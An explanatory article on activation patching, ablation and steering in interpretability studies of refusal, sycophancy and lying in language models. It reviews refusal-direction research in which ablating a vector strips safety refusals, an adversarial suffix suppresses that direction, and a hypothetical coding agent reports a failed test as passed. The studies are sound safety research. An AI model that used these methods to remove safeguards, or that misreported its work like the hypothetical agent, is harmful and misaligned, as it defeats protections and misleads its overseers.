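# Activation patching and ablation in studies of refusal, sycophancy and deception in language models

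## What swapping or deleting part of a model's internal state can show

In activation patching and ablation, a researcher runs a language model on a text, changes some of the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and measures how the answer changes. Patching replaces those numbers with ones from a run of the same model on a different text. Ablation removes the contribution of one part of the model by setting it to zero or to an average value. Both techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what a model does by the computations inside it. Researchers have used them to study three behaviours that matter for safety: refusing harmful requests, agreeing with users who are mistaken, and stating falsehoods.

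Most safety testing consists of sending a model prompts and reading its replies, which is quick and covers many cases. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that such tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent. The tests are also weak when the output itself hides something, as in deception. Looking inside the model helps if what one finds there drives the behaviour. If an internal detector flags a reply as deceptive, for example, the flag may be a false alarm, and one way to check is to change the flagged activation and see whether the reply changes. Correlations also do not answer what-if questions, such as whether a reply would have been harmful had nobody intervened, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, that safety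 questions tend to take this form.

### The parts of a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words or fragments. For example, the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). A model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the set of numbers the model computes at one layer and one token position.

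The layers do not overwrite each other's work. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to:

x (after the layer) = x (before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from several attention heads, components that move information from earlier token positions to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at a single position. The activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the final vector as the sum of the token's starting vector and every layer's addition. The experiments are feasible because a researcher can subtract one term from this sum and leave the others alone, although later layers then compute their own additions from an altered input.

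After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and then into probabilities. The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits. A token whose logit is 4 higher than another's is about 55 times as probable. The model then appends the chosen token to the text and runs again, so a researcher who wants to alter a whole reply has to repeat the intervention for every token.

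Chat models receive the user's words inside a chat template, which is fixed text that marks where the user's turn starts and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. The markers after the request are a convenient place to take measurements, because the model has by then processed the full request but has not yet written anything. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took their measurements there in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

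### Refusal, sycophantic agreement and lying

Refusal means declining a request. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Phrase matching does not show whether the rest of the reply is harmful, or even coherent, so they also had a second model, Llama Guard 2, classify each reply as safe or unsafe.

Sycophantic agreement means dropping a correct answer to match a user's mistaken opinion or doubt. If the model gives the same wrong answer when nobody has offered an opinion, it has made an ordinary error, so a test needs at least two runs per question, one with the user's opinion or doubt and one without.

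A false output is a lie only if the true answer is available to the model and it states something else anyway. Many of the falsehoods models produce do not meet this condition, including errors caused by gaps in training data and invented references. The simplest check is to ask the same question neutrally and see whether the model answers it correctly.

Researchers study two kinds of deception. In instructed lying, the model states a falsehood because the prompt tells it to. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, to answer incorrectly when judging whether statements about cities, inventors, chemical symbols and similar topics were true or false. The model still gave the correct answer for 40% of the statements, so even in a simple task, an instruction to lie does not guarantee a false answer. In strategic deception,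 the model misleads someone in pursuit of a goal, without being told to lie. A hypothetical example is a coding agent that reports a failed test as passed so that its task counts as finished. Strategic deception is harder to study because the experimenter has to show the goal as well as the falsehood.

### What a probe shows

The easiest way to examine a model's internal state is with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as truth, from activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If it sorts new examples accurately, the property can be decoded at that layer, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues explain that the probe may have learned something that only correlates with the property, or that later layers may not use the information.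 A complex enough probe can also find patterns in noise.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that small text models encoded some properties incidentally. Probes could read a property well above chance even when it was random noise irrelevant to the model's task. A common safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's. This catches a probe that has memorised its examples, but it does not show that the model uses what the probe found.

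Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the features that line up with a truth probe also affect a model's answers. Using Gemma and a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained tool that splits activations into many features, few of them active at once, they ranked the features by how closely each one lined up with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to small changes in it. Only 12 features appeared in the top hundred of both lists. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting 16 that ranked high only on the probe list flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. When the researchers ranked features on half the data and tested on the other half, the difference narrowed, with 12% flipped for features high on both lists and 8.5% for those high only on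 the probe list. The features that only the probe favoured therefore had a weak effect on the answers, though a stronger one than random features.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe reads by deleting it and seeing what happens. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes earlier work that removed information such as parts of speech from activations. Removing information that a probe read accurately did not always have a large effect on the model's main task. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that deleting the single direction a probe uses does not remove the information, so the result cannot settle whether the model needs it. After a whole subspace (a set of several directions) was erased, no linear probe tried could recover the information, and the effect on the models showed that they depended on it. In every pretrained model tested, the layer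 where the probe read best was not the layer where deleting its direction did the most damage.

Probes can still be useful for safety, because a reliable correlation can be enough for an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe that detected the inputs that triggered a model's hidden, deliberately planted bad behaviour. It scored above 99% on a standard measure of how well a detector separates two groups.

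### Activation patching: copying between two runs

Patching starts from a pair of prompts that differ in one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out three runs. The researcher first runs the model on a "clean" prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. Next comes a "corrupted" prompt, "The Colosseum is in", for which the researcher records the output. The third run repeats the corrupted prompt but overwrites one activation with its stored counterpart:

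x (corrupted run, chosen layer and position) ← x (clean run, same layer and position)

The rest of the computation proceeds as usual. If the model now answers "Paris", the copied activation carried enough of the difference between the prompts to change the answer.

Lincroft and colleagues show that copying an activation into another prompt can give a different result from reading it directly. They took the activation at "Tower" in layer 20 and used the model's final step to convert it into a ranked list of words. "France" came first and "Paris" third. When they copied the same activation into the Colosseum prompt, the model answered "Paris".

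The choice of second prompt determines which parts of the model the experiment can detect, because patching does not reveal components that respond to both prompts in the same way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the Colosseum sentence. Translating the sentence into Italian reveals the parts of the model that deal with language, replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre reveals the parts that deal with the landmark, and changing "city" to "country" reveals the parts that select which fact to recall. In a study of refusal, the two prompts might differ in whether the request is harmful, and in a study of sycophancy, they might differ in what the user claims to believe.

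The way researchers corrupt the prompt also affects the results. Some earlier researchers added random noise to the subject of the sentence instead of swapping it. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, Zhang and Nanda found that noise produced a peak of importance around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from a swap. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that ordinary text never produces.

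Copying activations from the clean run into the corrupted one, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour. Copying in the other direction, which they call noising, tests which are necessary to maintain it. They warn that the two methods are not symmetric.

The heads that a patching experiment identifies can depend on which prompt's activations are copied into the other. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model refuses only when head A signals that the topic is dangerous and head B signals that the user wants practical help. The clean prompt is a harmful request, which the model refuses, and the corrupted prompt is a question about cookery history, which triggers neither signal. Copying A's output alone into the history question produces no refusal, because B's signal is still missing. Copying either head's output from the history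 question into the harmful request stops the refusal, so only this second experiment identifies both heads. If either signal were enough by itself, copying either head's output into the history question would cause a refusal, and replacing either one alone in the harmful request would change nothing.

Sites late in the model pass the restoring test easily, because their activations already contain the results of earlier layers. Copying the whole residual stream at the last layer and last token restores the clean answer, regardless of which parts of the model produced it.

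To put a number on a patch, researchers often use the logit difference, the logit of one answer minus the logit of its rival. Take an invented question with one right and one wrong answer. In the plain run, the right answer leads by 4. The researcher then adds a sentence in which the user favours the wrong answer, and the difference falls to −2, so the model now agrees with the user. Copying one activation at the final token from the plain run into the opinion run raises the difference to +1. Normalised as Zhang and Nanda do it, the result is

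(patched − opinion) / (plain − opinion) = (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5

A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the plain run's lead. Here the patch closed half the gap, which was enough to return the model to the right answer. The same patch looks more effective on other metrics. The table assumes that the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1.

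| Metric | Plain run | Opinion run | Patched run | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | +4 | −2 | +1 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Right answer on top | yes | no | yes | 1.00 |

Van Duijn and colleagues give the recovery formula using probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because components add to logits more or less independently, while a probability can change sharply or barely move depending on its starting value. They also note that a patch could bring the logit difference to 0 by scrambling the model until it had no preference. In this example, such a patch would score 0.33 without restoring anything. Checking each answer's logit separately guards against this.

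### Ablating a head or a direction, and steering

Ablation needs only one prompt. Because an attention head adds its output, call it a, to the residual stream, a researcher can take that output away again:

zero ablation: x' = x − a

mean ablation: x' = x − a + ā

Here ā is the head's average output over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda find mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning for a model. A head that added nearly the same vector to every text could look vital under zero ablation because later layers rely on that vector, even though it doesn't help the model tell texts apart. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching to both kinds of ablation in most situations. Ablation removes everything the head carries, including its information about grammar and topic, whereas a patch changes only what differs between the two prompts.

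Many of the experiments on refusal and deception act on a direction, a vector in activation space whose amount in an activation researchers take to track a concept or a behaviour. A common way to get one is the difference in means: the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful with harmless requests in this way to find what they call the refusal direction. Dividing the result by its length gives a unit vector r, and the dot product r·x measures how much of r an activation x contains. Directional ablation removes that amount and leaves the rest:

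x' = x − r(r·x)

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the activation be x = (5, 2) and the direction be r = (0.6, 0.8). The amount of x along r, its projection, is 5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6. Subtracting 4.6 times r, which is (2.76, 3.68), gives x' = (2.24, −1.68), whose projection onto r is zero.

Zero may be the wrong target, however. Suppose harmless requests have an average projection of 3. The original activation was 1.6 away from that average, and the ablated one is 3 away, so the deletion has made it less like a harmless request along this direction. The counterpart of mean ablation sets the projection to the average:

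x' = x − r(r·x) + 3r = (4.04, 0.72)

Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

x' = x + αr

With α = −1.6, steering takes (5, 2) to the same point, (4.04, 0.72). The methods give different results for (1, 3), whose projection is already 3. Setting the projection to the average leaves it unchanged, ablation lowers it to 0, and steering with the same α lowers it to 1.4. Steering moves every activation by the same amount, so a large α can push activations outside the range of values they take on ordinary inputs.

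### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers report the results of these experiments in two words from logic, and use them more loosely than logicians do. Barez and colleagues turn them into scores. For a set of components S and a metric averaged over a set of prompts:

necessity = 1 − (metric with S ablated) / (metric with the model intact)

sufficiency = (metric with everything except S ablated) / (metric with the model intact)

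If a model refused 90 of 100 harmful requests when intact and only 18 after an ablation, the necessity score would be 1 − 18/90 = 0.8. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating the test on the same number of randomly chosen components and measuring how the ablation affects unrelated behaviours. Without these checks, a researcher could mistake general damage to the model for a specific effect.

Other papers use "necessary" and "sufficient" for different tests. Heimersheim and Nanda call an activation sufficient if copying it into a corrupted run restores the behaviour. Arditi and colleagues call their direction necessary because ablating it stops refusals of harmful requests, and sufficient because adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Adding a vector to a model that otherwise works normally is a far weaker test of sufficiency than running only the part being tested, with everything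 else ablated. Their two claims also cover different layers, because they ablated the direction at every layer but added it at only one.

A finding of either kind holds for a set of prompts, a metric and a site (the layer, token position and component that the researcher changed), and it may not hold if any of these changes. Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching supports no claims about prompts outside the tested distribution. A null result at one site does not prove that the component had no role, since another component may have compensated for the change. The metric also limits what a result can show. Tiwari and colleagues counted how often deleting features changed the model's answer. On 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way, but the model became no more accurate. The features had a causal effect on the answers, but deleting them did not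 make the model honest.

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about refusal into three levels. If a layer's activations predict refusal, researchers can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activations changes the refusal rate, they can claim that the intervention works under the tested conditions, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Claims at the highest level are about which change inside the model would have produced a refusal in a single case where a jailbreak succeeded. Language models seem well suited to testing such claims because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. It is difficult, however, to choose the replacement value and decide what to hold fixed while the rest of the model responds.

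Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them, and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the experiments supported. They treated verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" as causal claims, though some researchers use these verbs only out of habit, so the result is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings.

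## How the refusal direction was found and tested

The search for a refusal direction began with *Refusal mechanisms*, a 2023 post in which Arditi and Obeso looked for attention heads involved in refusal in Meta's Llama-2 7B chat model. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same form, such as "Tell me how to make a pie", and copied activations from the harmful runs into the harmless ones. They measured refusal as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". Much of the effect on this score came from six heads at a single token of the chat template. When they patched only these heads, the model offered to help with the pie but warned that it would give no recipe containing illegal ingredients. When they also doubled the heads' outputs, the model refused outright, though its reply was still about making a pie.

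In answer to a reader's question, one of the authors reported that the model still strongly refused harmful requests after they ablated the six heads or replaced the heads' outputs with ones from a harmless run. The heads could trigger refusal, but the model could also refuse without them. Arditi and Obeso averaged the difference between the heads' outputs on harmful and harmless prompts. In the example they printed, subtracting the resulting vector from the residual stream did stop the refusal.

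A larger team then applied several kinds of patching and found the rough outline of a circuit, but little that explained refusal. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview posted in April 2024, describes how the team changed its plan. The team now hypothesized that many different harmful requests all produce one intermediate feature, and that refusal depends on this feature. If so, erasing it should stop refusals and injecting it should cause them. The full study, which Arditi and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year, covers 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

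### Extracting and choosing the vector

For each model, Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens that follow the request. They took the harmful prompts from published collections such as AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Each combination of layer and template token gave one candidate difference-in-means direction. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, so it had 160 candidates.

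To choose among them, the researchers used a further 32 prompts of each kind and a quick score that needs no full reply. Let P be the probability that the model's first token is one that usually opens a refusal, such as "I". The score is

log(P / (1 − P))

which is about 2.2 when P is 0.9 and about −4.6 when P is 0.01. The winning candidate was the one whose ablation lowered the score most on the harmful validation prompts, provided that it passed some other checks. Adding it had to make refusal likely on harmless prompts, and ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged. The researchers also excluded the last fifth of the layers. A vector from there might do little more than raise or lower the probability of the word "I", which would say nothing about how the model arrives at a refusal.

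The procedure finds whatever separates the two sets of prompts, which includes topic as well as harm. AdvBench requests are mostly about crime and weapons, while Alpaca requests cover cooking, grammar and general knowledge. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites an experiment by Petrov in which harmless prompts on matching topics yielded no working refusal direction. Whether the procedure works can therefore depend on the choice of harmless prompts.

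### The two tests

The first test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, which spans ten categories, including fraud, malware and privacy violations. Arditi and colleagues ablated the chosen direction at every layer and every token position while the model wrote its reply. Refusals fell sharply in all 13 models, and unsafe replies became common.

The second test used 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. The researchers added the vector at every token position, but only at the layer it came from. Because they added the difference at full length, it moved the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one at the position where they had measured the two averages. The models then refused ordinary requests. In an example from the preview, Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning because doing so would be "unethical and potentially harmful".

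Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, obtained much the same result on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. They followed the procedure on three versions: the base model, which has only learned to predict text; a version with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), meaning further training on example conversations; and Meta's finished Instruct model. For each version, they used the direction extracted from that version. The table gives the share of replies that opened with a refusal phrase, on 100 prompts of each kind.

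| Version | Harmful, untouched | Harmful, ablated | Harmless, untouched | Harmless, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| SFT only | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Instruct | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The results in the Instruct row are among the clearest in this field. In the SFT row, which is less often quoted, adding the vector made the model refuse everything, but ablating it left about four-fifths of the refusals in place.

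Phrase counts like these can miss refusals in unusual wording, and they can count a reply as a refusal when it opens with "As an AI, I must warn you" and then gives a full and harmful answer. Llama Guard 2, the classifier that supplied the second score, labels gibberish and answers that miss the point of the request as safe, so a model broken by an intervention could score as very safe. An unsafe label also does not mean that the answer is correct or would work. It helps to read the two scores together. If refusal phrases disappear and unsafe replies increase, the model has probably started to comply, but if the replies are still labeled safe, someone should read them.

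The reliability of the phrase count depends on the model. Young cites a comparison with human labels in which keyword matching reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.37 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect), while the best language-model judges reached about 0.81. On unmodified models, however, another study found that keyword counts stayed within 6 points of a GPT-4 judge. The large gaps may appear mainly after an intervention on the model, when the score matters most in these experiments. A fall from 0.98 to 0.01 is too big for such errors to explain, but they could account for a difference of a few points between two models.

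In the previous section's worked example, zero was the wrong target for ablation because harmless requests had a large projection of their own. This is less of a problem for the refusal direction. Arditi reported in *All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies* that most harmless prompts project close to zero on it, while harmful ones have a strongly positive projection. Deleting the component therefore does nearly the same thing as setting it to the harmless average, and the two versions worked about equally well. This is an informal remark in a forum thread, and it concerns the models the team had tested by then.

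### Side effects

Arditi and colleagues ran standard tests with and without the direction to check whether removing it damaged general performance. Most scores on MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) barely changed.

The exception was TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. For the largest model in each family, the score fell by between 1.0 and 3.5 points. The researchers point out that some of the test's categories, such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. A less cautious model could plausibly do worse on these questions without having lost any knowledge, though the scores alone do not establish this. The drop complicates using the same method to study lying, because it suggests that refusal and truthfulness share some mechanisms, or at least that their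 test questions overlap.

Capability tests can also miss changes in what a model tends to choose. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such changes in a task that never provokes a refusal. Models read the same briefings on 60 Warsaw-listed companies and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks. Two open models predicted a rise more often after refusal was removed, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 7.4 for Qwen3. They also wrote longer justifications. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose clearly in Qwen, so "less inhibited" does not describe the change well.

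Fafuła took the modified models from a public catalogue and compared them only with the originals, not with models that had an unrelated direction removed. The extra optimism might therefore come from losing the refusal direction in particular or from being edited at all. Either way, finding no loss on benchmarks does not show that the edit had no side effects.

### An adversarial suffix and the direction

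If the direction controls refusal, a prompt that gets around refusal might work by keeping the direction out of the activations. Arditi and colleagues tested this with one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their models. An adversarial suffix is a string of text, found by automated search, that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" compares harmful requests on their own, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random string of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the activations for harmful requests normally aligned strongly with the refusal direction. The random string changed this alignment only a little, while the adversarial suffix reduced it so much that the activations resembled those of harmless requests.

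To trace the component to its sources, the researchers then projected every head's output onto the refusal direction and ranked the heads by how much they contributed. The eight largest contributors added far less when the suffix was present. At the last token, these heads normally attended to the request, but with the suffix in place they attended mostly to the suffix. The suffix therefore seems to have reduced how much information these heads collected about the harmful request.

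This account of the attack is persuasive, but it rests on measurements rather than an intervention, and it covers only one suffix in one small model. The obvious next step would be to restore the missing component while the suffix is present and see whether the model refuses again. According to the preview, Zou and colleagues had earlier found directions in another model, Vicuna 13B, that accurately distinguished harmful from harmless requests even when a jailbreak suffix had stopped the model from refusing. If both results are right, a suffix can remove whatever triggers refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

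### How far "necessary and sufficient" holds

Arditi and colleagues chose their vector because removing it stopped refusals and adding it caused them. They selected it by looking only at the first token of each reply, then tested it for the same two effects on different prompts and scored whole replies. It had both effects in these tests too, so they are not a quirk of the prompts used to select it. But the vector was the best of 160 candidates, so it is not typical of them. The result shows that a vector with these effects exists in each model, but not whether other vectors would work as well.

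The preview, an earlier version, offers slightly better evidence for the second half of the claim. The team selected the vector only for its ability to stop refusals, yet it also caused them. The selection did not guarantee this result, but it is what one would expect if the same feature produces both effects.

The claim that the direction is necessary for refusal is weaker than the claim that it is sufficient, and the best evidence against it comes from the study itself. The researchers applied an equivalent form of the ablation to several models and tested them on 159 harmful requests from another collection, HarmBench, with and without each model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). For Llama-2 7B, a classifier labelled 79.9% of responses as harmful compliance without the system prompt and 22.6% with it. Adding the system prompt cut the rate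 from 61.0% to 6.9% in Llama-2 13B and from 62.9% to 4.4% in Llama-2 70B, but made little difference in the Qwen models.

Llama-2's system prompt explicitly instructs the model to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only tells the model that it is a helpful assistant. Llama-2 models may therefore be able to follow their instructions to refuse without using the refusal direction. Consistent with this, the preview mentions a finding by Zheng and colleagues that system prompts shifted activations along a different direction from the one that separates harmful from harmless requests, and that this shift affected how readily models refused. Whatever the explanation, the refusal direction can be called necessary only for refusing these requests under this prompt format, because Llama-2's system prompt was enough to restore most of the safe behaviour after the direction was removed.

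The effect of ablation also depends on how a model was trained. Du and colleagues' SFT-only model kept refusing after the ablation, so either it refuses through something the vector does not capture or the procedure picked a poor vector. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) report in *Base LLMs refuse too* that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, against 90% for the matching chat models. In two of the three, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, ablating the refusal direction nearly eliminated these refusals. In LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT, adding a direction caused refusals but ablating it did not stop them. That model was also less capable in general, so the date of its training data may not explain the difference.

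Arditi and colleagues found that the direction extracted from a chat model already separated harmful from harmless requests in its base version, and concluded that safety training uses an existing representation. Du and colleagues instead extracted a direction from the Llama base model. It had little in common with the Instruct model's direction and barely affected that model, whose refusal rate on harmful requests fell only from 0.98 to 0.95. Both results can hold despite their apparent disagreement, because the teams asked different questions. A direction found in the chat model can exist in the base model without being the one that a difference of means picks out there. Neither result shows that training leaves refusal unchanged.

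The 2024 result may not carry over unchanged to current models. Young compared five older open models with newer releases from the same developers. After direction-based removal, the newer releases kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than their predecessors, with no single trend by model age. An auditor would have to repeat the measurement on the model being audited, with the system prompt it will run under.

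The ablation removes the direction at every layer and token at once. Even when it works completely, it can show that refusal fails when the direction is absent everywhere, but not at which layer or token the model relies on it. Researchers returned to that question in 2026 by intervening at a single site.

Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as an existence proof and say that their method of extracting the direction relies on rules of thumb and is probably not the best one. They also warn that larger, proprietary or future models may behave differently. They named the "refusal direction" for its effect when removed or added, and are unsure what it represents, which could be harm, danger, or something with no name in ordinary language. Gemma's refusal to recommend books, which mentions harm, would fit several of these. Later work has separated harm from refusal, as *Minionese* (2026)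 recounts, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

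## Whether refusal rests on one direction, and what that direction stands for

Arditi and colleagues left open whether vectors other than their refusal direction would work as well, and what that direction represents. A difference of means cannot show what the direction represents, because harmfulness and refusal vary together in the usual prompt sets: the model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones.

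### A search for other directions

A difference of means gives one vector for each layer and token position, so it cannot show whether other vectors at the same place also control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such vectors by gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train neural networks. They started from a random vector and, without changing the model, adjusted the vector to reduce three penalties, called losses. The ablation loss is low when the model answers harmful requests after the vector is ablated. The addition loss is low when the model refuses harmless requests after the vector is added at one layer. The third loss is low when ablating the vector does not change the model's predictions on harmless requests. Without it, the search could settle on a vector whose removal breaks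 the model.

Wollschläger and colleagues used the older method to generate the target replies for the first two losses. They ablated the difference-in-means direction to get answers to harmful requests and added it to get refusals of harmless ones. The search is therefore for vectors that reproduce that direction's effects on the model's replies. It can find a different way of producing those effects, but it is poorly suited to finding a kind of refusal that the difference-in-means direction does not affect.

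In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, but ablating the direction found by gradient descent lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the drop was about 40% smaller on average with the gradient-descent direction. Some of the drop described in the previous section therefore came from the choice of vector and not from the loss of refusal.

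Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions in which every vector controls refusal. Take several unit vectors b₁ to bₙ at right angles to one another. The cone they span contains every vector of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it

For example, if b₁ points east and b₂ points north, the cone is the quarter of the map between east and north. The coefficients cannot be negative because subtracting a vector that promotes refusal would work against the others. To test a cone, the researchers drew 256 vectors from it, ablated each one on its own, and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

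The figure of five dimensions depends on how weak an effect one is willing to accept, so it is not a count of refusal mechanisms. As the researchers added dimensions, more of the sampled vectors had only a weak effect, and this happened faster in the smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance worsened considerably beyond four dimensions.

A cone's vectors are unlikely to work only because each overlaps with a single direction, d. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product after both are scaled to length 1, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For five vectors at right angles to one another, the squared cosine similarities with d add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is 0.2 or less. If an activation lay entirely along d, ablating that vector would leave at least 80% of it in place. So it is hard to explain why ablating any one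 vector in a five-dimensional cone works if only d matters, unless the ablation also disturbs what later layers add.

Requiring vectors to be at right angles to one another also affects what the search can find. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) treats refusal as a manifold, a structured region of activation space that contains many closely related directions. A search for widely differing vectors would map such a region poorly.

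### Why orthogonal directions can still interact

Two vectors at right angles are orthogonal, and removing one of them does not change how much of the other an activation contains. If r·v = 0, then

r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x − (r·v)(v·x) = r·x

Deleting a vector v leaves the amount of an orthogonal vector r unchanged only at the place where the deletion happens. Later layers compute their additions from the whole altered activation. Suppose that a later layer adds 3r whenever the amount of v is above 2. Deleting v stops that layer from adding r, so all the layers after it receive less r. Wollschläger and colleagues found this sort of interaction after training a refusal vector to be orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction. Ablating either one made later activations align less with the other.

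They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer considered. The researchers added a fourth loss that penalised such changes and found several directions that were close to independent of the older direction and of one another. Ablating any of these new directions reduced refusals more than ablating a random vector did, though each further direction had a weaker effect.

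Ablating several of these directions together gives better evidence for separate mechanisms. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew with each direction added. It did not grow this way when the ablated directions were difference-in-means directions from different layers, as one would expect if they were copies of the same signal. But the search enforced independence only by cosine similarity and only at the last token of harmful prompts, so the directions could still interact elsewhere. Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have missed fully distinct mechanisms because they trained every direction on the same target replies.

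Removing a single direction can reduce refusal much more in one model than in a closely related one. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) covers three models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Removing one direction cut refusals of harmful prompts from 95% to 13% in Ouro-1.4B, but only from 98% to 75% in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and from 95% to 89% in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking.

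### Eleven kinds of refusal

These experiments all used harmful requests, but models can also decline a request because it is incomplete, has no definite answer, needs an ability the model lacks, or treats the model as a person. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 sets of prompts covering these cases, several kinds of unsafe request, and harmless requests that sound alarming. For each set, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 of its prompts and 32 harmless ones.

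In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between directions for different kinds of refusal was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly orthogonal. Directions from different samples of the same kind had a similarity of about 0.95 or higher, so sampling noise does not explain the lower similarity between kinds. The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and content policy and the other for missing abilities and information.

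Steering nearly erased these differences. The researchers used 100 harmful and 100 harmless test prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each type. With strong steering in Gemma, all 11 directions raised refusals to at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. Rates this high leave little room for differences between the directions to show. At a lower strength, the directions were not equally powerful, and refusals of harmless prompts ranged from 38% to 82%. In Qwen 7B, the direction for incomplete requests barely changed either refusal rate.

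Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities, or that treated it as a person.

A simplified calculation shows how several representations can act as one control knob. Suppose that each kind of refusal has a direction made of two equal parts, a component s that all kinds share and a component u that belongs to one kind. If s and all the u's are unit vectors at right angles, the directions for two kinds are

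d₁ = (s + u₁)/√2 and d₂ = (s + u₂)/√2

Their cosine similarity is 0.5, in the middle of the measured range. Adding either direction adds the same amount of s, so if refusal depends on s, both directions cause refusals equally well. Ablation is different. If an activation equals d₁, removing d₁ leaves nothing. If it equals d₂, removing d₁ leaves

d₂ − 0.5d₁ = (0.5s + u₂ − 0.5u₁)/√2

Half of the shared component remains, which may be enough for the model to refuse. Two directions can therefore look interchangeable when used for steering but have different effects when ablated.

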